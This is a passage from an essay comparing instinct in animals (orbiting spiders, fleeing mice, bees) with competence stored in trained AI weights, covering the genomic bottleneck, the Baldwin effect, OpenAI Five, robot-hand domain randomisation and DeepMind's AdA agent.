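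All four spiders built a web within two days of their release. The webs built on Earth were always asymmetric. In orbit, symmetry depended on the lamps, which were on one side of the box and shone for 12 hours a day. Webs that the spiders began in the dark were quite symmetric, but some begun in the light had the hub shifted towards the lamps, much as it shifts upwards on Earth. While waiting for prey, the spiders in orbit mostly faced away from the lamps when they were on and in random directions when they were off. The spiders could take up to an hour to change position after the lamps switched on or off.

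Light had apparently replaced gravity as the cue for "up", but this does not mean that the spiders worked out the substitute themselves. Some other web-builders already use light to find their way back to the hub, and Zschokke and colleagues suggested that a second sense of direction is useful whenever the gravity organs fail or give a confusing signal. These organs probably register movement between the two halves of the body, which shift constantly while a spider builds. So although weightlessness was new, spiders may already have had to cope with faulty gravity signals.

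In the dark, the spiders had neither cue and still built orb webs. A sense of up and down therefore affects where the spider puts the hub, but it can build the rest of the web without one, probably because it can take many measurements from the threads it has already laid. The webs built in orbit were less regular, however. Three raters who did not know where each web came from gave them an average of 2.8 out of 8 for regularity, against 5.6 for those built on Earth. With only two spiders in each place, the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Webs in both places became less regular over time, perhaps because old silk accumulated in the cramped boxes. Cross spiders had already built webs in orbit on the Skylab space station in 1973, so the evidence that spiders can do this does not depend on these two.

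### A refuge learned in seconds

What the spiders did in orbit requires little learning, but a mouse fleeing a threat has to learn where the nearest refuge is, because it can't inherit that knowledge. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) put mice in a circular arena with 20 holes, only one of which led to a shelter. After giving the mice seven minutes to explore, they projected a dark, expanding spot overhead, which frightens even mice that have never met a bird of prey.

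The mice reacted in about a fifth of a second. They turned their heads towards the shelter and ran to it in an almost straight line. They did this even when the spot was between them and the shelter, so they were not simply running away from danger. A frightening sound made them flee in every trial in the open, but in only 6% of trials when they were already inside a shelter.

To find out what guided the run, the researchers rotated the arena's outer ring and the nearby landmarks while a mouse was in the middle. Every mouse ran to where the shelter had been. In another test, they removed a shelter from the centre. The mice ran to the empty spot and stopped there, although mice normally dislike open space. The run therefore ends when the mouse reaches the remembered place, whether or not that place is safe.

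One visit to the shelter, in some cases as short as 18 seconds, was enough for mice to remember its location and escape to it accurately. When the researchers moved the shelter and let nine mice find it, four ran to the new location at the next alarm. Four of the other five ran to the old location and then straight to the new one. When the shelter was closed, the mice mostly froze instead of running, and a slowly expanding spot made them freeze in 95% of trials. They began to flee again once the shelter reopened.

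Vale and colleagues concluded that escape draws on internal models of the world that the mice rapidly update. A simpler mechanism would explain much of this. An animal that keeps a running total of its own turns and steps always knows the direction and distance back to its starting point, and the researchers thought that fleeing mice probably navigate this way. On this account, the mouse inherits the rule "if there is a refuge, run to it, and otherwise freeze", and learns where the refuge is. It learns this location far faster than it learns most other things. In earlier experiments with the same kind of arena, in which the experimenter placed the mice in the centre, they took days to learn to find the hole accurately.

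Instinct also helps animals choose between several escape routes. Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022), in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, found that mice favour short paths that lead roughly towards the shelter, even at the first threat, after about ten minutes in a new environment. The mice cannot have learned this preference by comparing escapes, which would be a deadly way to learn in the wild, so the researchers attributed it to an inborn rule of thumb applied to a layout the mice had just explored.

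Learning affects both where mice flee and whether they flee at all. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, researchers showed mice 24 expanding spots, one every 40 seconds, starting faint and gradually gaining contrast. Afterwards, 59 mice failed to flee in 171 of 177 tests.

### Behaviour that is harder to explain

Stored responses are a less convincing explanation when an animal seems to choose a route in advance or solves a task unlike any it meets in nature. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders, often reaches its prey by a detour. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species of *Portia* and its relatives. Each spider began on a tower from which it could see two boxes, only one of which held prey. To reach the prey without crossing water, which these spiders avoid, it had to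 climb down and take the correct one of two walkways. It could no longer see the prey after leaving the tower, and it sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway first. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than expected by chance.

The spider must therefore remember something of what it saw on the tower. Cross and Jackson took this to be a representation of where the prey was, though it might be less than a complete plan. Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), who studied how *Portia* scans possible routes, pointed to a simpler way of choosing one. The spider follows continuous features with its eyes and turns back when it meets a gap, so it looks mostly at the unbroken route. It could then head for the part it had looked at most. The spider would still be testing options before acting, which places *Portia* on Dennett's Popperian floor, but it would do so by eye rather than by imagining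 the journey. Either way, the ability is closely tied to hunting.

Wild mice that dodge other mice may be using an inherited escape response, or moves they have learned from experience, rather than intentionally deceiving them. *Catch me if you can* describes free-living mice that dodged others entering a chamber through a tube, and treats the dodging as suggestive of intentional deception. It argues that the dodging cannot be inherited flight because a fleeing mouse would have gone to the far wall. But Vale and colleagues had shown that frightened mice run towards a remembered refuge, even past the threat, so an inherited escape response need not take a mouse to the far wall.

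Bumblebees have learned the task least like their natural ones. Loukola and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, gave bees sugar water for moving a small ball to the centre of a platform. Some bees first watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, which it always chose because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place during its training. When the observers had their turn, all the balls could move, and the bees generally chose the nearest, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved. Bees that watched a real or model bee learned better than those that saw a hidden magnet move the ball or had no demonstration.

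The researchers saw this as a sign that the bees had understood the goal rather than copied the movements. A more modest explanation is that the demonstration drew a bee's attention to balls and to the centre, and the bee learned the rest through reward. An observing bee might choose the nearest ball only because it reaches that one first. Moving balls may also come more naturally to bees than it seems. Later experiments found that they repeatedly roll small balls without any reward, which some researchers interpret as play. Even on the modest explanation, the result is not trivial, because the bees learned a task they do not face in nature.

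A 2024 study suggests that bumblebees are good learners with a limited ability to invent. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues used a box that a bee could open only by moving one part out of the way and then pushing another. Untrained bees did not discover the solution alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, which otherwise earned nothing. Yet about a third of the bees that spent time with a trained demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward. Here too, attention to the right parts of the box, followed by ordinary learning from reward, might be enough to explain how they learned.

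### What the argument can take from animals

These cases support the weak version of the claim (competence within one niche), and the spiders in orbit give some support to the middle version (competence across related environments). But the examples probably overstate what instinct can do, because biologists tend to study what animals do well. The things a spider cannot learn are far more numerous but attract less interest.

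The animal evidence also suggests that a "stored response" is seldom a finished answer. The goose inherits a way of steering an egg rather than a set path for it, and the mouse inherits a tendency to remember where its refuge is rather than a direction to run. In machine-learning terms, a fixed policy that responds only to its current observation might be enough to steer an egg or follow the sound of a leak. It could not guide the mouse's escape, because two mice in the same spot, seeing the same shadow, should run in different directions if they have explored different arenas.

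To match the mouse, an agent needs some memory of its own experience. A policy with fixed weights can have such a memory. This is not general intelligence, because learning where a shelter is does not enable a mouse to learn unrelated tasks. But the argument then depends on what training prepares an agent to notice and remember. A wasp keeps track of how many caterpillars each nest needs because that number mattered to her ancestors. If success in a new situation depended on a quantity that had never mattered before, an inherited routine would not track it, and the animal would need a broader kind of learning, such as the bees used to move the balls.

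## What evolution writes into genomes and what AI training writes into weights

An inherited routine, such as a wasp's inspection of her nests, depends on brain circuits that grow under the influence of genes. Selection changes those circuits only indirectly, by making some versions of genes more common than others according to how many offspring their carriers leave. In most AI training, an algorithm adjusts the network's connections directly. This difference affects how much competence each process can store and how well that competence carries over to new situations.

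### More synapses than the genome can list

Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. But the genome can store only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounded this up to a gigabyte, about an hour of streaming video.

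The wiring of the brain needs far more. Zador assumed 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or 10^14 synapses in all. To specify where one synapse leads, one has to pick out a single neuron among 10^11, which takes log₂(10^11), or about 37, bits:

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain. Zador put the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts it at five to six for the cortex, which is still large enough for the argument to hold.

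The genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, so a complete chart of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 squares and takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, roughly 2,000 times as many. The wiring is in fact largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Zador compared this extreme to a lookup table that development turns into a circuit.

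In larger animals, the genome must contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. Zador called this compression the "genomic bottleneck". A rule can be much shorter than the structure it produces. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, although such a simple grid could not do much.

The arithmetic limits how many independent details of wiring an animal can inherit, but it does not determine how much behaviour can be innate. Web-building might need only a tiny part of a spider's genome if a short rule is enough to grow the right circuits. One way to test whether skills can survive this kind of compression is to compress a skilled artificial network and see what it can still do.

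### Skills that survive compression

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues used two networks, a large one that performs the task and a small "genomic" one that generates the large one's weights. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, 10 digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. The labels loosely imitate the molecular tags that help growing nerve fibres find their targets.

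The researchers trained the large network briefly on the task and adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They then used the small network to generate a new large one and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the simplest experiment. They measured innate ability by scoring each new large network before training it.

The full network has 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers) and classifies about 98% of handwritten digits correctly after ordinary training. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated a full network that got 94% right with no training of its own. A genomic network with only 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, generated one that still got 79% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the genomic network had stored a particular arrangement of weights, not just their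 typical sizes.

Colour photographs of objects such as airplanes and cats were harder. At 92-fold compression, the network scored 76% before practice, compared with 89% for a fully trained one. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance was nearly perfect even at 3,570-fold compression.

These results make it more plausible that a small genome can store a skill. But even the compression achieved on BeamRider is less than a hundredth of what Zador's arithmetic implies for a human brain, and the tasks are simple. The method also updates the genome with what each large network learns. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and animals' genes do not work this way. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledged that this was unrealistic but argued that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution.

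Zador had also hoped that compression would preserve general features and discard details that matter only to one task. The evidence for this is mixed. A genomic network trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing, and even slowed learning a little. One trained on the photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although it had 92 times fewer parameters. Compression gave the networks a better start on the photographs but did not make them learn any faster.

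The result most relevant to new situations comes from a simulated cheetah rewarded for forward speed. Uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran conventionally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network did badly at first but improved within several hundred trials, much faster than an uncompressed network transferred from normal gravity. The inherited skill therefore helped the network learn in the new conditions, but it was not enough by itself.

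In an earlier experiment, agents inherited part of a network without compression. In *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) evolved populations of 50 simulated walkers on four kinds of terrain, and the walkers also learned by reinforcement during their lifetimes. Newborn agents inherited two of the six layers of the network that chose their actions, while the other layers started at random. Before any practice, they made small, economical movements towards the finishing line, whereas fully random agents flailed.

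The inherited layers also helped on four terrains that the agents' ancestors had never met. On one of these, newborn agents earned more than agents learning from scratch did in their whole lifetimes. Agents that inherited every layer from a long training run started well on new terrain, but on two of the four they later fell behind even those that had learned from scratch. Agents that inherited less had more room to learn. Feng and colleagues claimed to be the first to introduce instinct into machines, but Hallawa and colleagues had already given their agents inherited reactions in 2020.

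More recent work has focused on efficiency. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used a small genomic network to generate the connections between identical modules of a memory network. One task was to report whether the last n binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to 40. With 80 neurons per module, each link between modules has 6,400 weights, so training the links directly takes more computation with every module added, while the genomic network stayed almost the same size. The networks it generated also withstood random changes to their connections better, especially when the modules were small. This shows that a compact rule can specify a large working structure, but it doesn't test instinct, because the connections that produced the answers still had to be trained.

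### When instinct is better than learning

Storing a response in the genome may not be worthwhile, even if there is room for it. Zador imagined two species that perform equally well as adults. Species X achieves 98% of its adult performance at birth, while species Y starts at 50% and needs a month of learning. Other things being equal, X will outcompete Y, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. But Y can win if learning makes its adults better than X's, for example because they know where the local fruit is.

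The biologists Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, made the comparison more precise by separating two aspects of a changing environment. One is how often the same fixed action is best, which we can call *p*. The other is how reliably an individual's experience indicates the best action, which we can call *q*. If there are two possible actions and learning costs nothing, an animal that always takes the fixed action is right with probability *p*, and one that follows its experience is right with probability *q*. Learning is better when

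$$q > p$$

Suppose flies must lay their eggs on either apple or pear. Apple is the better choice in 70 out of 100 generations, and a fly's experience indicates the better fruit 90% of the time. Flies that always choose apple are right in 70 generations, while flies that follow their experience are right in 90. Selection therefore favours learning, unless the time and energy it takes reduce reproduction by more than the 20 extra correct choices increase it.

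Now suppose apple is better in 95 generations. Following experience still gives 90 successes, but always choosing apple gives 95. A fly should choose apple even when its experience favours pear, because that experience is misleading about two times out of three. Pear is better in only 5 generations, and experience correctly favours it in 4.5 of these on average. In the other 95, experience wrongly favours pear 9.5 times on average. If *p* were 70%, experience favouring pear would be right 27 times out of 34, and the fly should follow it.

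A changing world therefore doesn't always favour learning. If the best action varies between generations but is stable within a lifetime, *p* is low and *q* can be high, so selection favours learning. If conditions change so fast that experience is useless by the next day, *q* is low too, and a fixed response may do just as well or better. In 2009, Dunlap and Stephens tested this by varying *p* and *q* in populations of fruit flies for 30 generations. Some patterns of change favoured learning, while others selected against it.

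Their next experiment moved from whether animals learn to what they learn. *Origins of Knowledge* recounts that rats link tastes with sickness, and sights or sounds with electric shocks, more easily than the reverse. Biologists had long explained such "prepared learning" by the history of the species, but Dunlap told UMSL (2014) that these explanations were just "Monday morning quarterbacking", made after the fact. Testing the idea in advance requires controlling the species' history.

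In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014), flies encountered quinine, a bitter substance, paired with colours and odours. The researchers controlled how reliably each kind of pairing indicated where the flies should lay their eggs, and bred the next generation from the successful eggs. After 40 generations, flies from populations where odour had been reliable learned better about odour and less well about colour, while the opposite happened where colour had been reliable. Selection had changed which evidence the flies learned from, without fixing where they laid their eggs.

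The same comparison suggests that an AI policy can succeed by storing an action if that action is right in all the training environments. If the right action varies between episodes and early observations reliably reveal it, training should favour a policy that uses those observations. In the first case, training doesn't reward learning, so the agent may not learn when it meets something new, even with plenty of evidence available.

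### The Baldwin effect

Learning and instinct can also affect each other over many generations. An animal's ability to learn affects which genes survive, even though its genes do not carry what it learned to its offspring. Biologists call this influence the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. In some cases, a behaviour that each generation once had to learn becomes innate, a process called genetic assimilation.

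Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated the effect in *How learning can guide evolution* (1987) with a deliberately difficult problem. Each individual in their simulation had a network of 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene could make its connection present, make it absent or leave it undecided. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible settings was useful, and getting 19 connections right was no better than getting none right.

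Without learning, evolution rarely has a fitter individual to select. In a population of 1,000 with fixed connections, the chance that at least one individual has the right setting is only about one in 1,000. If one did appear, mating would probably break up its combination of genes in the next generation.

Hinton and Nowlan therefore started with about half the genes undecided, a quarter right and a quarter wrong. Each individual had 1,000 trials, in which it set its undecided connections at random and stopped if it found the right setting. About three individuals in 1,000 start with no wrong genes and so have any chance of success. One with 10 undecided genes has 1,024 combinations to search, so its chance of finding the right one in 1,000 trials is about 62%. The number of offspring depended on how quickly it succeeded:

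$$\text{fitness} = 1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

where *n* is the number of trials left when it found the answer.

Individuals with more correct genes had fewer connections to guess, so they tended to succeed sooner and left more offspring. Within a few dozen generations, the wrong genes almost disappeared and the correct ones became much more common. Learning in effect allowed selection to favor genomes that were nearly right, even though offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

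But many genes stayed undecided. An individual with five undecided genes needs only about 32 trials on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4 out of a possible 20. Learning then works so well that there is little selection pressure to replace it.

This second tendency was much stronger in a more recent experiment. In *Relocating Nonlinearity*, Le (2026) evolved small computer programs whose output went to a separate learning algorithm. The algorithm started from scratch for every program in every generation, and nothing it learned was inherited. Le recorded how well each program's own output matched the answer (innate accuracy) and how well the program and algorithm together did after learning.

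Across 63 combinations of problem and learning method, the programs evolved to solve the whole problem themselves in only four. Three of those four had no separate learner, so the program had to supply the whole answer. The gap between innate and learned performance grew in 44 combinations. On one problem, the best program's innate accuracy fell from 71% to 39% over the generations, while its accuracy after learning rose from 71% to 100%.

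That problem was to tell whether an even or an odd number of four inputs were negative. A program that adds up the inputs gives a poor answer by itself, but its total shows how many inputs are negative, and the learner can work out the rest. Once a learner is available, selection can therefore favour programs whose output helps the learner over programs that give good answers themselves.

Le's result is less surprising given that the programs' fitness depended only on their performance after learning, so learning carried no fitness penalty. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, individuals had fewer offspring the more trials they used. Le cites earlier work by Giles Mayley, who argued that assimilation happens only when the fitness penalty of learning outweighs the protection learning gives to genes that would otherwise fail. Selection experiments on fruit flies have also shown that learning can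 speed up genetic change in some circumstances and slow it in others. Whether long evolution turns a useful learned behavior into instinct therefore depends partly on how much having to learn it reduces an individual's fitness.

### What changes when training writes the weights

Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Natural selection involves no such calculation for individual connections. Zador thought supervised training might as well be called "supervised evolution", because it has to capture both what animals inherit and what they learn.

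A trained network can also store much more information than a genome. The language model GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up 2.8 trillion bits, more than 450 times the capacity of the human genome. This is a limit on storage, not a measure of what GPT-3 learned. But a network can therefore store many special cases that a genome would have to cover with a common rule, so competence from stored responses is more likely in AI than in animals.

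The extra room may also make this competence less reliable outside the training range. The uncompressed cheetah could keep an odd way of moving that happened to earn rewards, and it adapted slowly when gravity changed. More storage also delays the point at which, on Ngo's account, a system has to infer some patterns from others. But size is not the only factor. A large enough variety of training examples can also force a network to find common rules, which partly substitutes for the bottleneck in animals.

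A second advantage for AI is that developers can copy a trained network's weights exactly, so a million copies can use what one long training run produced. A mouse's memory of the local shelters is lost when it dies, so each generation has to learn them again. Copying makes it worthwhile to store things in weights that change far too quickly for genes to track, such as the streets of a particular town, although all the copies go out of date together.

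Early mistakes also do less harm in AI training than in nature. Species X beat species Y partly because incompetent young animals die, whereas an agent trained in a simulator only has to be competent by the time people use it. Its training can therefore include experiences that would be fatal in nature, and can continue until the weights encode responses to even rare dangers, though only those the simulator includes.

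### Learners, animals and ghosts

Some critics think comparing AI training with evolution is a mistake. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution mostly selected learning processes and the rewards that guide them, and supplied little of what people know. He was disputing the prediction that AI capabilities will rise suddenly, as human abilities supposedly did, and that existing safety methods will not be able to handle the change. Pope attributed the rapid rise in human abilities largely to culture, which let people pass on knowledge that had previously died with each individual. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so he saw no reason to expect the same jump.

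Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, estimated in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that these regions produce nothing useful until they have learned something during life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains inherited reactions and drives that steer the learning. Byrnes compared evolution to a human programmer who designs a learning algorithm, and an individual's life to the training of that algorithm.

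Zador and Byrnes agree that the genome can't list the connections of a human brain, but they draw different conclusions. Zador expects compressed rules to supply a good deal of structure, such as a readiness to map places or recognise faces, which experience then fills in. The compression experiments support him to the extent that a short genome can still produce a skilled newborn. They do not show that the human cortex works this way, and inherited circuits elsewhere in the brain could produce much of what newborn animals do.

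If Pope and Byrnes are right, people acquire most of their competence by learning, which makes it a poor example of stored responses. Their argument applies less to spiders, which can build webs without practice. Gradient descent may change connections much as learning in a brain does, yet still fill the role of evolution for an agent whose weights are fixed before use.

A similar disagreement arose in 2025 over language models. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He contrasted the models with animals, which learn from experience without anyone showing them the correct response. In his view, anyone who fully understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

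Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals do not start from scratch. A zebra can run soon after birth, which it could not learn to do by sending random signals to its muscles until something earned a reward. Most of that ability comes from evolution. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they start by training a network to predict an enormous amount of human text. Karpathy called this stage, known as pretraining, "our crappy evolution". It gives a model a useful starting point, and AI companies then add reinforcement learning on particular tasks.

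Karpathy thought a model pretrained on text was less like an animal than a ghost, a statistical imitation of the people who wrote the text. His zebra example is good evidence that animals don't learn everything by trial and error. It is a weaker answer to Sutton's complaint about imitation, because reading about how to ride a bicycle gives the reader no feedback on their balance. Later reinforcement learning supplies some of the missing feedback, but only for tasks that developers can let the model practise and can score.

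Karpathy suggested that ghosts might be to animals what planes are to birds. Zador had used the same comparison in 2019 to argue the opposite. He noted that a plane flies faster than a bird but cannot dive into water to catch a fish, and he thought that only a machine built like a brain could match the set of abilities people call general intelligence. He also wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's abilities in language or reasoning. Language models have since made that judgement obsolete by learning from text rather than by imitating how a genome wires a brain.

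The analogy with instinct is also least informative for models trained on text. A language model learns from explanations, plans and corrections written by people with general intelligence, so even an answer it has simply stored may contain the result of someone else's reasoning. A spider's instinct for building webs did not come from such a record. An agent such as OpenAI Five, which learned its game from reward, is much more like an animal with instincts.

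## Agents trained on very long simulated experience

OpenAI Five practised Dota 2 for the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, put its total experience at about 40,000 years. Its training ran for 180 days, spread over ten months in 2018 and 2019. It learned by playing against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

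This is good evidence for premise 1, that enough varied experience yields policies that work across the range of that experience. Premise 3, that many new situations are close enough to that range, is harder to test because an agent can succeed in a new situation in two ways. The situation may lie within the range that training covered, so what worked in training still works. Or training may have produced a fast learner, which finds out during the test what is different and adjusts. An agent that relies on coverage can easily lack general intelligence, but it should fail outside that range. A fast learner should cope with more, but it is also partway to general intelligence as Chollet and Yudkowsky define it.

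### What was new to OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five encountered very little that was new to it apart from its human opponents. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their system supported only 17 of the 117 characters, called heroes, available in the ordinary game. Hand-written rules, rather than the learned policy, determined the order in which heroes bought items. The team also left out a few items that let a player control several units at once.

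Within these limits, the training games varied a great deal because the heroes and their purchases changed at random. If no hero appears twice in a match, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million match-ups between two teams of five. At 45 minutes a game, 40,000 years is about 470 million games, enough to play every match-up almost 100 times. All 117 heroes would allow about 22 quadrillion match-ups, and the same amount of practice would cover only a tiny fraction of them. Limiting the heroes therefore made it much easier to succeed by practising the possible match-ups in training.

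OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days to find out whether people could exploit it with unfamiliar strategies. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That figure includes 3,140 games counted as wins because the human team abandoned them. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it.

The simplest explanation for the win rate is that human play was nearly always close enough to what the policy had met in self-play. The network also had a memory, so it may have adjusted to its opponents during a match, but we can't tell from a win rate whether it did.

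When the publisher released a new version of Dota, or when the team altered the network, OpenAI's engineers transferred the old weights to a compatible new network and continued training. They did this more than twenty times, and moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against Team OG. This saved them from starting again, but it means the agent's skill at each new version came partly from further training, not just from the original policy.

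### Varying the simulator

No simulator matches reality exactly, so a robot trained in simulation always meets something new in the real world. Domain randomisation prepares it for the mismatch. The designers choose properties that might differ, such as friction, gravity, object size and motor delay, and randomise their values in each training episode, so that a single policy has to work across the whole range. If the ranges are wide enough, the policy should also work on the real robot, because real conditions will be like one more variation.

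Akkaya and colleagues used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Standard software worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy only had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

In earlier work, the team had spent months adjusting the ranges by hand. They now automated the process:

1. Start with one simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
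2. Pick one property at random and set it to the top or bottom of its range. Draw the other properties at random from their own ranges.
3. Test the policy under these conditions until there are enough results to average.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, widen the range at that end. If it is below a lower threshold, narrow it.
5. Repeat, and meanwhile keep training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

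The team measured the variety of the resulting environments as

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln(h_i - l_i)$$

where *d* is the number of properties, and *h* and *l* are the top and bottom of each property's range. If every range doubles in width, *H* rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers used a simpler task in which the hand turned a block to one requested position after another. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 turns. The averages below come from 500 attempts per policy in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

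| Ranges used in training | Training time | Variety (*H*) | Turns in simulation | Turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, midway | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, larger and longer run | Not given | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

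The two policies that trained for 13.8 days give the most informative comparison, since they differed only in their training environments. The automatic ranges were typically at least 60% wider than those set by hand. Both policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the one with wider ranges completed 13.3 turns and the other 2.7. Ten attempts are few, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Variety made the difference, because the length of training was the same. In the other rows, variety increased with the amount of training, so the two effects are hard to separate.

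Training length still matters because a policy needs time to master a wide range of environments. When the team trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, wider ranges took longer to learn. Starting with one environment and gradually widening the range was much faster.

Variety had an even clearer effect on the separate network that located the Rubik's cube in camera images. Without randomisation, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to 7.8° on real images, so accuracy in simulation was a poor guide to accuracy on real images.

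Such competence can be fragile. A policy from the team's earlier work originally averaged 18.8 turns of the block on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after changes to the hardware and the rest of the set-up.

### How an agent can learn while its weights stay fixed

A policy might handle blocks of different slipperiness by using one cautious grip for all of them, or by estimating how slippery the current block is and adjusting its grip. The second approach usually requires memory. OpenAI gave both OpenAI Five and the robot hand recurrent networks, in which some of the values computed at one step feed into the next. The weights stay fixed while the agent acts, but these values keep changing, so they can carry information about what has happened so far. The weights determine how the agent uses that information.

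Suppose half the blocks in training are slippery. After a small push, a slippery block slides 90% of the time, and an ordinary one slides 20% of the time. If the block slides once, the probability that it is slippery rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 82\%$$

If the block slides again on a second push, the probability rises to about 95%. A policy whose internal values track this evidence can tighten its grip after two pushes. Nobody has to program the calculation, because training rewards policies that drop fewer blocks, and one way to drop fewer is to store information about how the block has behaved.

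Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training slowly changes the weights in an outer loop, producing a policy that can learn quickly in an inner loop, during a single episode. Akkaya and colleagues thought that varied training environments encourage meta-learning. A network facing only a few environments can memorise a solution for each, but if there are too many to memorise, it does better to work out which kind of environment it is in. They reported clear signs that the hand's policy did this.

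This is a limited kind of learning, like a mouse's memory for its shelter. The hand can learn about friction because friction varied in training and affected its reward.

### New tasks in a few attempts

DeepMind applied the same idea to whole tasks, not just physical properties. In 2021 it introduced XLand, a 3D world in which software generates the terrain, the objects, the goal and sometimes other players. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules about how objects interact. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into new objects when they come close together. The team trained an agent called AdA in this extended world. Some rules were hidden, so AdA had to discover them by experiment.

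The team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to generate a training pool of 25 billion tasks, out of more than 10^40 possible tasks. AdA trained for 100 billion steps. It made 7.5 decisions per second, so if each step is one decision, this is about 420 years of experience. In each episode, it had one to six attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory.

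The team then tested AdA, with its weights fixed, on 1,000 tasks from the same generator that were not in the training set. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of them. It kept improving when it had 8 or 13 attempts, though it had never had more than 6 in training.

AdA's improvement from one attempt to the next is strong evidence that training had produced a fast learner, because a policy that stored one action for each observation would not be expected to improve. In one hand-made task, objects disappeared if the agent combined the wrong pair. AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts and sometimes reached a dead end. After finding the right pair, it collected and combined the objects more efficiently in later attempts. With eight attempts, its final score was close to that of a version given extra training on the test tasks.

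The experiment also included the fairer test of stored responses that the Obelisk Team's grid-world study lacked. The researchers trained another agent that had only one attempt at each task, so all its training rewarded a good first attempt. On new tasks, it did about as well as AdA did on its first attempt. Learning to use several attempts had therefore not made AdA worse at the first, and AdA could improve on later attempts.

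On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved about as quickly over successive attempts as human players did. The players reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison of how quickly they improved is more reliable than the comparison of skill. AdA also solved some tasks that the players could not, probably because these required complex control.

However, people solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in XLand. A general learner might have discovered this within a few attempts. AdA's failure suggests that its ability to learn was itself limited to situations like those it had trained on. It could learn new combinations of objects and rules because it had practised that kind of learning on a vast number of tasks.

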